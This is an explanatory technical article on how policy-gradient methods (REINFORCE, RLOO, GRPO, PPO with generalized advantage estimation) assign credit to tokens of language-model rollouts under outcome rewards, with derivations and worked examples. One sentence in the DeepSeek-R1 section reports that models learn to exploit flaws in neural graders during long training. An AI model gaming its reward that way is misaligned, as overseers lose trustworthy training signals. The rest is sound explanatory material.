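# How policy-gradient training assigns credit across successful rollouts in language models

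## How language models are trained on rewarded answers

In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores what a system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Policy-gradient methods do this by estimating which small change to the system's parameters would raise its average reward, and making that change. Developers of language models rely on these methods to train for mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. The model usually receives a single reward, at the end of an attempt that may run to thousands of words. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of the attempt contributed to the outcome.

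### One question, sixteen attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on questions in mathematics, coding and logic without first fine-tuning it on human-written solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program compared each final answer with the known one. For maths problems, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the program could find it. The training algorithm then changed the model's parameters to make the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. Each training step covered 32 questions, or 512 attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

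The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the model put its reasoning between two tags, separate from the answer. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to grade the reasoning because it had observed that models learn to exploit the flaws of such graders during long training runs.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open recipe for refining language models, gave this kind of training its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The recipe replaces a learned judge with a verification function, which returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For school arithmetic, the function compares the last number in the text with the reference answer. For instructions such as a required format, it checks whether the text follows them. Tulu 3 set the reward for a correct answer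 at 10, but 1 is more common, and the arithmetic that follows uses 1.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text generated so far, and samples one from this distribution. The distribution is called the policy, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the text generated before position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, from the first generated token to the last, and the outcome reward is the score at its end. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the standard way to express this in reinforcement learning terms, in which each token is an action and the reward is a single number assigned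 to the final token, with 0 at every earlier position.

### From one reward to an update for every token

Training aims to raise the expected reward, the average over all the rollouts the model might produce, each counted according to its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

This sum covers too many possible texts to compute, and the checker is a program that outputs 0 or 1, so it can't be differentiated. The REINFORCE algorithm avoids both problems. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced it for small neural networks with random outputs.

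The derivation takes three steps. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of $J$ is $\sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The derivative of a logarithm then gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over rollouts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

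An average can be estimated from samples, so sixteen attempts at a question yield a usable (if rough) estimate. Finally, the probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\, R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big]$$

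Each term in the sum is the score of one token, which is the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely at that position. The reward $R$ multiplies the whole sum and has no index $t$, so every token's score is multiplied by the same $R$. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows how to implement this in about two lines of code, which add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a rollout and multiply the total by the one number assigned to the rollout. Automatic differentiation does the rest.

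A standard refinement gives different actions different amounts of credit by dropping the rewards that arrive before each action. OpenAI's *Proof for Don't Let the Past Distract You* shows that these earlier rewards contribute nothing, on average, to that action's part of the gradient. In a game that awards points throughout, dropping them gives a late move a smaller total than an early one. When the only reward comes at the end of a text, there is nothing to drop, so every token still gets the same amount. Reinforcement learning elsewhere often also discounts, shrinking a reward according to how long after the action it arrived. Lambert notes that language-model training almost never does this, because the reward is a judgement of the whole text and there is no principled reason to count its early tokens for less.

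Williams proved in 1992 that, with a common learning rate, the expected REINFORCE update points along the gradient of expected reward. He also reported that the version for multi-step episodes with one reward at the end was especially slow, which he found unsurprising because it works by "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Both findings also apply to language models.

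Tokens with the same multiplier can still change by different amounts because their scores differ. A language model produces a raw number, or logit, for each candidate token and converts these numbers into probabilities. The derivative of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. This factor is 0.01 for a token the model gave a 99% probability and 0.9 for one it gave a 10% probability. With the same reward, the gradient term for the second token's logit is therefore 90 times as large, whether or not either token helped earn the reward.

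With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula as it stands pushes successful rollouts up and ignores failures altogether. Practical versions subtract a baseline $b$, a reference value such as the average reward over the attempts at the same question, and multiply the scores by $R-b$. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the baseline is 0.25. Every token in the four successes then gets 0.75, and every token in the twelve failures gets −0.25. The difference $R-b$ is the rollout advantage. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient alone because at any position the scores of the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, cancel:

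$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the expected update, because the constant multiplies a term whose average is zero. The proof requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled token, a condition that *ARCA* (2026) states explicitly for language models. Strictly, the average should therefore leave out the attempt under evaluation, though including it only shrinks the expected update by a constant factor (15/16 in this example). The baseline reduces noise but doesn't distinguish between tokens within a rollout. Neither does GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, which rescales the same difference between reward and baseline. PPO, an older related algorithm, can distinguish between them because it trains a second model to predict success from partial text.

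The derivation also assumes that training is on-policy, meaning that the rollouts come from the model in its current state. Every update changes the model, so in principle every update needs fresh attempts, but Lambert observes that real systems only approximate this. DeepSeek's run generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so every batch after the first updated a model slightly different from the one that wrote it. More importantly, in on-policy training the model learns only from the attempts it happens to write. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the baseline, so every multiplier is zero and the correctness reward for that question contributes nothing to the update.

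### Imitation gives every token a target

Supervised fine-tuning, the older way to teach a language model to solve problems, trains the model on example solutions. A person or a stronger model writes an answer, and training raises the probability of each token in it. Course slides from Stanford (2026) give the objective as maximizing the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. The gradient of this objective is a sum of token scores, each with a weight of 1.

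This is nearly the formula above, because with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, REINFORCE trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts. But a weight of 1 has a different meaning here. A demonstration specifies which token should come next at each position, and the task is to reproduce all of them. The tokens in a rollout are the model's own random samples, and the reward is evidence that the last few formed a correct answer, but only indirect evidence about the rest.

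Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* distinguishes dense feedback from the sparse feedback that reinforcement learning provides. Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem and gets the wrong answer, 21. Reinforcement learning moves the model away from the whole attempt, but doesn't indicate whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made a calculation error. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 50 tokens or the 32,768 that DeepSeek initially allowed. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess without a coach, by playing games and hearing only who won.

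Rewards give a model little feedback, but learning from them avoids some problems with imitation. A model that has studied only flawless solutions has had no practice recovering from its own mistakes, so one early error can lead it further and further from anything it saw in training. According to the Stanford slides, an imitator also cannot outperform its demonstrator or improve through practice. DeepSeek gave much the same reason for skipping demonstrations at first, saying that human examples would cap the model's performance and keep it from finding approaches that people don't use. Hybrid methods grade each token of the learner's own attempts, but they need a stronger model to do the grading.

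### What a correct answer leaves open

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized outcome rewards in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If a model attempts a maths problem a hundred times and gets three attempts right, training raises the probability of every token in those three, including any wrong turns the model took before it found the solution. Karpathy described this as "sucking supervision through a straw" and called the result noise, though he granted that imitation alone was worse. Statistical noise cancels out over enough samples, but it is not obvious that credit for wrong turns does, or how many samples that would take.

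It can also be hard to tell which parts of an attempt were wrong turns. DeepSeek published parts of a rollout from partway through training, in which the model is asked for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$ for $a>1$. The model squares the equation twice and reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, then breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again by squaring the original equation. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to rethink, and reports a sudden increase in the word "wait" during training. That reading may be right, but the algebra printed before the interruption is correct and the restart begins by repeating it, so the interruption may have been needed to reach the solution or may only have delayed it. If the final answer was right, REINFORCE would have applied the same multiplier to the squaring, the decision to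 start over and the remark about the aha moment.

Rewarding everything in a successful rollout may reinforce incidental features along with whatever made it succeed. Suppose a correct rollout goes back to check a result and also announces an aha moment. Checking is a planning strategy, a way of choosing and ordering steps that could be used on quite different problems. The announcement could be a spurious correlate, something that appears more often in successes without causing them. The reward for that single rollout doesn't distinguish between the two. If training does come to favour the strategy, the difference must come from other attempts at the same question, the way tokens share parameters, or what the model was already inclined to write.

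## The advantage each token gets in REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

Policy-gradient algorithms for language models multiply each token's score by a number, called the advantage, and add up the results. They differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. In REINFORCE and GRPO, all the tokens of a rollout normally share one advantage, so a decisive step gets no more credit than a filler word. PPO computes a separate advantage for each token, although how much this helps depends on the quality of a second model.

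The ideal multiplier would be the true token advantage, the change in the chance of success from choosing this token, compared with the policy's average choice at that point:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the question plus the text so far, $V(s_t)$ is the model's chance of success from there, and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is its chance after writing the token $y_t$. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) points out that using the advantage, $Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$, as the multiplier raises a token's probability only if the token is better than the policy's average choice, and that it gives the gradient estimate nearly the lowest possible variance.

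Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so $Q(s_t, y_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$. The token's true advantage is therefore how much it changes the chance of success. Over a whole rollout, these changes add up to $R - V(s_0)$, the outcome minus the chance of success at the start. If a rollout starts with a 25% chance of success and succeeds, its tokens' true advantages add up to 0.75, but REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.25 gives each token an advantage of 0.75.

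### One number per rollout

REINFORCE with a baseline gives every token of rollout $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - b$$

Implementations differ in their choice of $b$. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) describes a moving average of all the rewards so far in training, while the sample code in Lambert's *Lecture 4* uses the average over the current batch. Both averages usually mix questions of different difficulty. With a baseline of 0.5, a success gets an advantage of +0.5 whether the model nearly always gets that question right or nearly always gets it wrong.

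Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) samples $G$ rollouts for each question and compares each one with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Leaving out the rollout's own reward from its baseline makes the gradient estimate unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole answer as a single action because only complete answers earn a reward, so every token in the answer gets the same advantage. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) also applies RLOO this way, using one advantage for both the reasoning and the answer.

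*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The left side has a token index $t$, but nothing on the right depends on it, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a second model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it, so it varies within a rollout. GRPO therefore gives uniform credit when it is used with outcome rewards, as it normally is in RLVR.

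Suppose a group has eight rollouts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The success then gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38.

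| Successes out of 8 | Group average only (success / failure) | RLOO (success / failure) | GRPO (success / failure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +1.00 / −0.14 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +0.86 / −0.29 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.57 / −0.57 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.14 / −1.00 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "group average only" column gives the advantage in Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Lambert shows that multiplying this advantage by the constant $G/(G-1)$ produces the RLOO advantage. GRPO's division matters more than this constant factor because it changes how much each question counts relative to the others, which introduces a bias.

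The figure of 2.65 for a lone success is $\sqrt{7}$, and the pattern holds for any group size. With one success in $G$ rollouts, the average reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{G}\right)} = \sqrt{G-1}/G$. The advantage of the success is then

$$\frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \frac{G-1}{\sqrt{G-1}} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1, a lone success gets +3.87. In a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, it would get +7.94 under a reward of 0 or 1. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by $G$. Lambert's sample code calls a PyTorch function that divides by $G-1$ by default, which gives a lone success in eight about 2.47.)

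A large advantage for a lone success doesn't make the group's whole update large, because only one rollout has it. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write each rollout's contribution as its single advantage times one direction $\psi_i$, the sum of its token scores. If a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds and the rewards are 0 and 1, the average contribution simplifies to

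$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat{A}_i \psi_i = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar{\psi}_{\text{success}} - \bar{\psi}_{\text{failure}}\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the successes and over the failures. The factor in front is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.5 for four. GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which this formula leaves out. That division gives tokens in short rollouts more weight than tokens in long ones, but still treats the tokens within a rollout alike.

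### Groups that produce no update

When all the rollouts in a group succeed, or all fail, GRPO's advantage formula gives 0/0. Implementations therefore add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage in the group zero. Lambert lists undefined advantages from such groups among the common silent bugs in this kind of training.

Groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail are not rare. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ rollouts with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, the probability is about 10% for a question the model solves a quarter of the time and about 85% for one it solves 2% of the time. In the second case, it is still 27% with 64 rollouts. The model can therefore learn nothing from most of its attempts at a question it sometimes solves.

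Mishra and colleagues describe the result as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They add that advantages become small when nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts succeed, but this is true only of rollouts with the more common outcome. Even in their version, which leaves out the standard deviation, a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 0.88. In standard GRPO, it gets a larger advantage than any success in a group of eight with more successes.

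DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, filters out uniform groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO for mathematics, requires each group to contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The filter keeps uniform groups from taking up space in a batch, but the model still learns nothing from a question it never solves. REINFORCE with a batch-wide baseline can learn from uniform groups. If the batch average is 0.5, eight successes on one question each get an advantage of +0.5, and the model becomes more likely to write all of them.

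### PPO gives different tokens different amounts

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) gives different advantages to different tokens of a rollout even when the only reward comes at the end, although people often say it treats them all alike. Mishra and colleagues derive uniform credit from the fact that, with a single final reward, the total reward still to come is $R$ at every position. But an advantage also has a baseline, and their derivation replaces the value of the current text, $V(s_t)$, with the value of the bare question, $V(s_0)$. GRPO makes the same replacement, but having only a final reward doesn't require it, and PPO keeps $V(s_t)$.

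To estimate $V(s_t)$, PPO trains a critic, a second model that predicts the final reward from a partial rollout. It then turns these predictions into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. The first step is to measure how much the prediction changes at each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is 0 until the last one, and $\gamma$ is the discount. After the last token, the next value is 0, because no reward remains. GAE then adds up the changes from the current token onward, with weights that shrink according to a second parameter, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1:

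$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Language-model training almost always sets $\gamma = 1$. If $\lambda$ is also 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum reduces to

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, only $\delta_t$ remains, the critic's direct estimate of the true token advantage. In the following made-up example, a successful rollout has five steps, each standing for one token, and the critic initially estimates a 25% chance of success.

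| Step | Critic's prediction, before → after | Uniform, $b=0.25$ | PPO, $\lambda=1$ | PPO, $\lambda=0.95$ | PPO, $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral remark | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Wrong turn | 0.25 → 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | −0.15 |
| Notices the error | 0.10 → 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.50 |
| Routine calculation | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
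| States the answer | 0.90 → right (1) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

With $\lambda = 1$, PPO clearly distinguishes the tokens, giving the step that notices the error nine times the advantage of the final answer. But the wrong turn gets 0.75, the same as the neutral remark before it. The formula subtracts the prediction made before the token, so within this one rollout the damage a token does can't affect its own advantage. The damage lowers the next prediction instead, which raises the advantage of the step that follows.

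With $\lambda = 1$ and $V$ between 0 and 1, PPO never gives a token in a success a negative advantage, because $1 - V(s_t)$ is at least zero. Likewise, it never gives a token in a failure a positive one. Tokens in the same rollout can therefore differ in how much credit they get, but not in its sign, unless something else changes the reward or the advantage. PPO often subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token for drifting away from the original model, and many implementations also subtract the batch's average advantage. Either can make a small positive advantage negative. The critic's output also isn't capped at 1, so a prediction of 1.05 would make the advantage negative in a success.

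With $\lambda$ below 1, a token in a success can get a negative advantage without any of these complications. In the example, 0.95 isn't low enough, because the recovery comes immediately after the wrong turn. If the model continued for 100 tokens before recovering, while the critic's prediction stayed at 0.10, the later gains would count toward the wrong turn's advantage with a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%, so that advantage would be roughly −0.14. Training would make that token less likely even though the answer was right. Rollout-level methods can't do this within a single success.

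### A poor critic weakens the distinction

These differences between tokens are only as accurate as the critic's predictions. A critic that outputs the same value $c$ everywhere gives every token $R - c$ when $\lambda = 1$, which is uniform credit again. When $\lambda = 0$, it gives $R - c$ to the last token and zero to the rest. A critic whose predictions vary for the wrong reasons is arguably worse. If its prediction drops whenever the text contains the word "wait", training with a low $\lambda$ penalizes the word even when the pause was useful.

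The harm from an inaccurate critic depends on $\lambda$. Schulman and colleagues showed in 2015 that with $\lambda = 1$ the critic's errors don't bias the gradient, however large they are, because the prediction acts only as a baseline, though the errors can still add noise. With $\lambda$ below 1, an inaccurate critic biases the gradient, and more samples don't remove the bias.

The critic also learns from the same sparse signal as the policy. With $\lambda = 1$, its target is 1 at every token of a successful rollout, so it can learn that a particular step mattered only from differences across many rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic partly because it may be hard to train a value function that is accurate at each token when only the last token earns a reward, and partly to save memory. Lambert puts the weights of a critic for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 14 GB.

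Long reasoning makes the problem worse. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) tested setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 and starting the critic from a reward model, which learns to score finished answers. Developers had carried over both habits from training on human preferences. On tasks that need long reasoning, the model's outputs became much shorter and its performance fell. The paper traces the failure to bias in the critic. This is plausible because at $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on later changes halves about every 14 tokens, so the real outcome has essentially no direct effect on a token 1,000 positions before the end. That token's advantage depends almost entirely on what the critic predicts over roughly the next hundred tokens.

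*VAPO* (2025) keeps the critic and tries to repair it. It first trains the critic on rollouts from a frozen policy, using their actual outcomes as targets, until its predictions fit well. It also adopts the idea of using different values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. An earlier method, VC-PPO, had set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages. With $\lambda = 1$, the real outcome reaches the critic undiminished. (Sampling several continuations from the same partial text would estimate its value without a critic, but at a much higher cost.)

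Ahmadian and colleagues drew a more sceptical conclusion. They ran PPO on a Llama-7B model with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward was lower the lower they set $\lambda$. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in all their comparisons, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. But their tasks were dialogue and summarization, scored by a learned model of human preferences, so the results are little evidence of whether a well-trained critic could help find the decisive step in a long proof.

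### Several updates from one batch

Writing rollouts is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps from the same batch, typically one to four by Lambert's account. After the first step, the model is no longer the one that wrote the text. PPO and GRPO correct for this with an importance ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

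Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed limiting the effect of this ratio. For each token, training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio within the stated range and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Suppose the model gave a token a 10% probability when it wrote it, and the advantage is positive. Training can raise that probability as usual until it passes 12%, at which point the token's gradient becomes zero for the rest of the batch. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero below 8%. A token that has moved in the wrong direction keeps its full gradient, so the limit never blocks a correction.

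Unless clipping zeroes a token's gradient, the multiplier on its score is $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$. At the first step every ratio is 1, so all the tokens in a GRPO rollout have the same multiplier. At later steps, one token's multiplier may be 1.1 times the advantage while another's is zero. These differences depend on how far each token's probability has already moved, which isn't evidence of whether the token helped. Clipping can also introduce biases.

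Clipping matters more in some experiments than in others. In the 2017 experiments by Schulman and colleagues on seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO scored 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0. In the language-model runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made no meaningful difference. The run in *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling, so its ratios stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. DeepSeek-R1's run made several updates per round, so its ratios could differ from 1.

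### Variants in common use in 2026

Published work in 2026 mostly builds on GRPO. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, survey a large number of newer methods and organize them by which of GRPO's weaknesses they address. Lambert's textbook compares the variants with the widest influence:

- DAPO keeps GRPO's advantage, drops uniform groups, and allows a larger increase in a token's probability before clipping takes effect.
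- GSPO uses one ratio for the whole rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios, so that it clips or keeps the rollout as a unit.
- CISPO puts a limit on the ratio itself but leaves every token with a gradient, so that rare and possibly important tokens don't drop out of the update.

Lambert reports that GSPO and CISPO came from organizations that train large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token and tend to have unstable token ratios. The penalty for drifting from the original model, once standard, has become less common in reasoning work. Textbooks and surveys can only describe what developers publish, so they are weaker evidence about how the strongest commercial models are trained.

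None of these three variants changes the advantage within a rollout. In Lambert's comparison, PPO is the only policy-gradient method that requires a learned critic, and so the only one that gives each token its own advantage. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 56 methods for assigning credit more finely, from work published up to July 2026, but still treats a single advantage per rollout as the reference point. According to the same survey, DeepSeek-R1's rollouts on AIME 2025 average about 23,000 tokens, and GRPO would give every token in a rollout of that length the same advantage.

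## What a token receives on average over many rollouts

Averaged over every rollout the model might write, GRPO's update is the same as if each token had received its true advantage, even if all 23,000 tokens of a successful rollout receive the same one. Within that one rollout, filler may gain as much as the step that solved the problem. But raising a token's probability lowers the probability of the other tokens the model could have written at that point, and those also appear in successful rollouts. If a choice makes no difference to success, its gains and losses cancel on average.

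### A choice that matters and one that doesn't

Suppose a model starts every answer with either "Okay" or "Right", each half the time, and the word doesn't affect anything that follows. The model is then equally likely to choose method A, which succeeds 80% of the time, or method B, which succeeds 20% of the time. It succeeds half the time overall, so the baseline is 0.5.

A successful rollout that starts with "Okay" and uses A has an advantage of 0.5. The factor $1-p$ for a chosen token's own logit is also 0.5, so the rollout raises the logits of "Okay" and A by 0.25 each (before the learning rate). Critics of outcome rewards object to this uniform credit.

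Rollouts that take the alternative also change these logits. When the model chooses B, the derivative with respect to A's logit is $-p$, or −0.5. A success with B therefore lowers A's logit, and a failure with B raises it. The table includes every case and treats each choice separately.

| Rollout | Share, for method A | Push on A | Share, for "Okay" | Push on "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the token, succeeds | 40% | +0.25 | 25% | +0.25 |
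| Has the token, fails | 10% | −0.25 | 25% | −0.25 |
| Has the alternative, succeeds | 10% | −0.25 | 25% | −0.25 |
| Has the alternative, fails | 40% | +0.25 | 25% | +0.25 |
| Average | | +0.15 | | 0 |

The averages don't depend on the baseline. Without a baseline, failures contribute nothing and each success raises the logits of the tokens it contains by 0.5. The average change to the logit of "Okay" is still zero, because half the successes start with "Right" and lower the logit of "Okay" by the same amount. The average change for A is still $0.4 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.15$.

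Method B corresponds to the wrong turn in Karpathy's objection. Training reinforces B in the 10% of rollouts where B happens to succeed, but the other rollouts outweigh these, so B's logit falls by 0.15 on average.

### Why the credit for other tokens cancels

A rollout's advantage mixes the effects of all its tokens. At any one position, with $s_t$ the text so far and $y_t$ the token the model chose, the advantage splits into three parts:

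$$R - b = \underbrace{V(s_t) - b}_{\text{before the token}} + \underbrace{Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)}_{\text{the token itself}} + \underbrace{R - Q(s_t, y_t)}_{\text{after the token}}$$

*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition for agents that act over several turns. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar split and calls the other tokens' share "aliased credit".

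The expected update comes from multiplying each part by the token's score and averaging. The part before the token is the same number whichever token the model chooses. It therefore multiplies the average score at $s_t$, which is zero, by the same identity that makes baselines harmless. The part after the token also vanishes, because for a given text and token the average of $R$ over all continuations is $Q(s_t, y_t)$ by definition. Only the true token advantage remains:

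$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big]$$

The result for whole rollouts comes from averaging over the texts that can precede each position, then summing over positions. As before, the baseline must not depend on the chosen token, and training must be on-policy so that the score uses the same probabilities the token was sampled from.

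For the logit of a token $v$, the right-hand side simplifies to $\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\, A(s_t, v)$. In the example, A's probability of 0.5 times its true advantage of 0.3 gives the 0.15 in the table. For a given advantage, the average push is proportional to the token's current probability. If the model chose a method only 1% of the time, a true advantage of 0.3 would give it an average push of 0.003.

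### Filler after a good step, and a phrase before one

Suppose that after choosing A the model writes "Now" or "So", again with equal probability and no effect on success. The chance of success is already 80%, so rollouts that contain either word at this point have an average advantage of $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$. On average, rollouts with "Now" raise its logit and rollouts with "So" lower it by the same amount, so the average push on "Now" is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0$. If the model almost always wrote "Now", there would be little to cancel, because the score of a near-certain token is close to zero.

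Averaged over many rollouts, GRPO contributes nothing to tokens with no causal role, as *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) accepts. Mishra and colleagues' statement that irrelevant preamble and filler are "reinforced equally" when a rollout succeeds through one correct step applies only to a single rollout. Apart from GRPO's division by length, a decisive token gets its full true advantage on average, no matter how much filler surrounds it. *OPPO* instead says that the signal at decisive tokens shrinks in proportion to their share of the rollout.

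A phrase that comes before the good step can deserve credit for making that step more likely, even if it solves nothing by itself. Suppose the model first writes either "Let me compare the options" or "Let me start", with equal probability, and then chooses A 70% of the time after the first phrase and 30% of the time after the second. The chance of success is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$ after the first phrase and 0.38 after the second. The first phrase therefore has a true advantage of +0.12 and receives an average push of +0.06.

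That credit depends on the current model. If training continued until the model chose A every time, both phrases would lead to an 80% chance of success and the true advantage of each would be zero. The average push toward the first phrase would stop, and the outcome reward would not push the model back.

The same argument applies to longer stretches of text. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), correct chains of reasoning have a positive expected GRPO advantage if they lead to right answers more often than flawed chains do.

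When the average push is zero, the choice itself adds nothing to the expected update of any parameter. The probability of "Now" can still drift, because updates for other tokens change parameters that also affect it.

### GRPO's rescaling

GRPO divides by a standard deviation that the rollout's own reward helps determine, so the proof above doesn't cover it directly. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) covers this case for choices that don't matter. It calls a state routine if every action the agent might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards. Its example is a coding agent that has already decided to inspect some test failures. The agent can run the full test suite, run only the failing test or read a saved log, with little effect on its chance of fixing the bug. But the rest of the attempt depends on whether it decides the bug is in the parser or the optimizer.

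The average push in a routine state is provably zero for any advantage computed only from the group's final rewards, including GRPO's. With the other rollouts held fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on its own reward. In a routine state, that reward has the same distribution whichever action the agent takes, which for rewards of 0 and 1 means the same chance of success. The average advantage is therefore the same for every action, and it multiplies an average score of zero. Under GRPO, the pushes cancel only on average, so individual updates still contain noise. A perfect critic would avoid this noise by giving every routine action an advantage of exactly zero.

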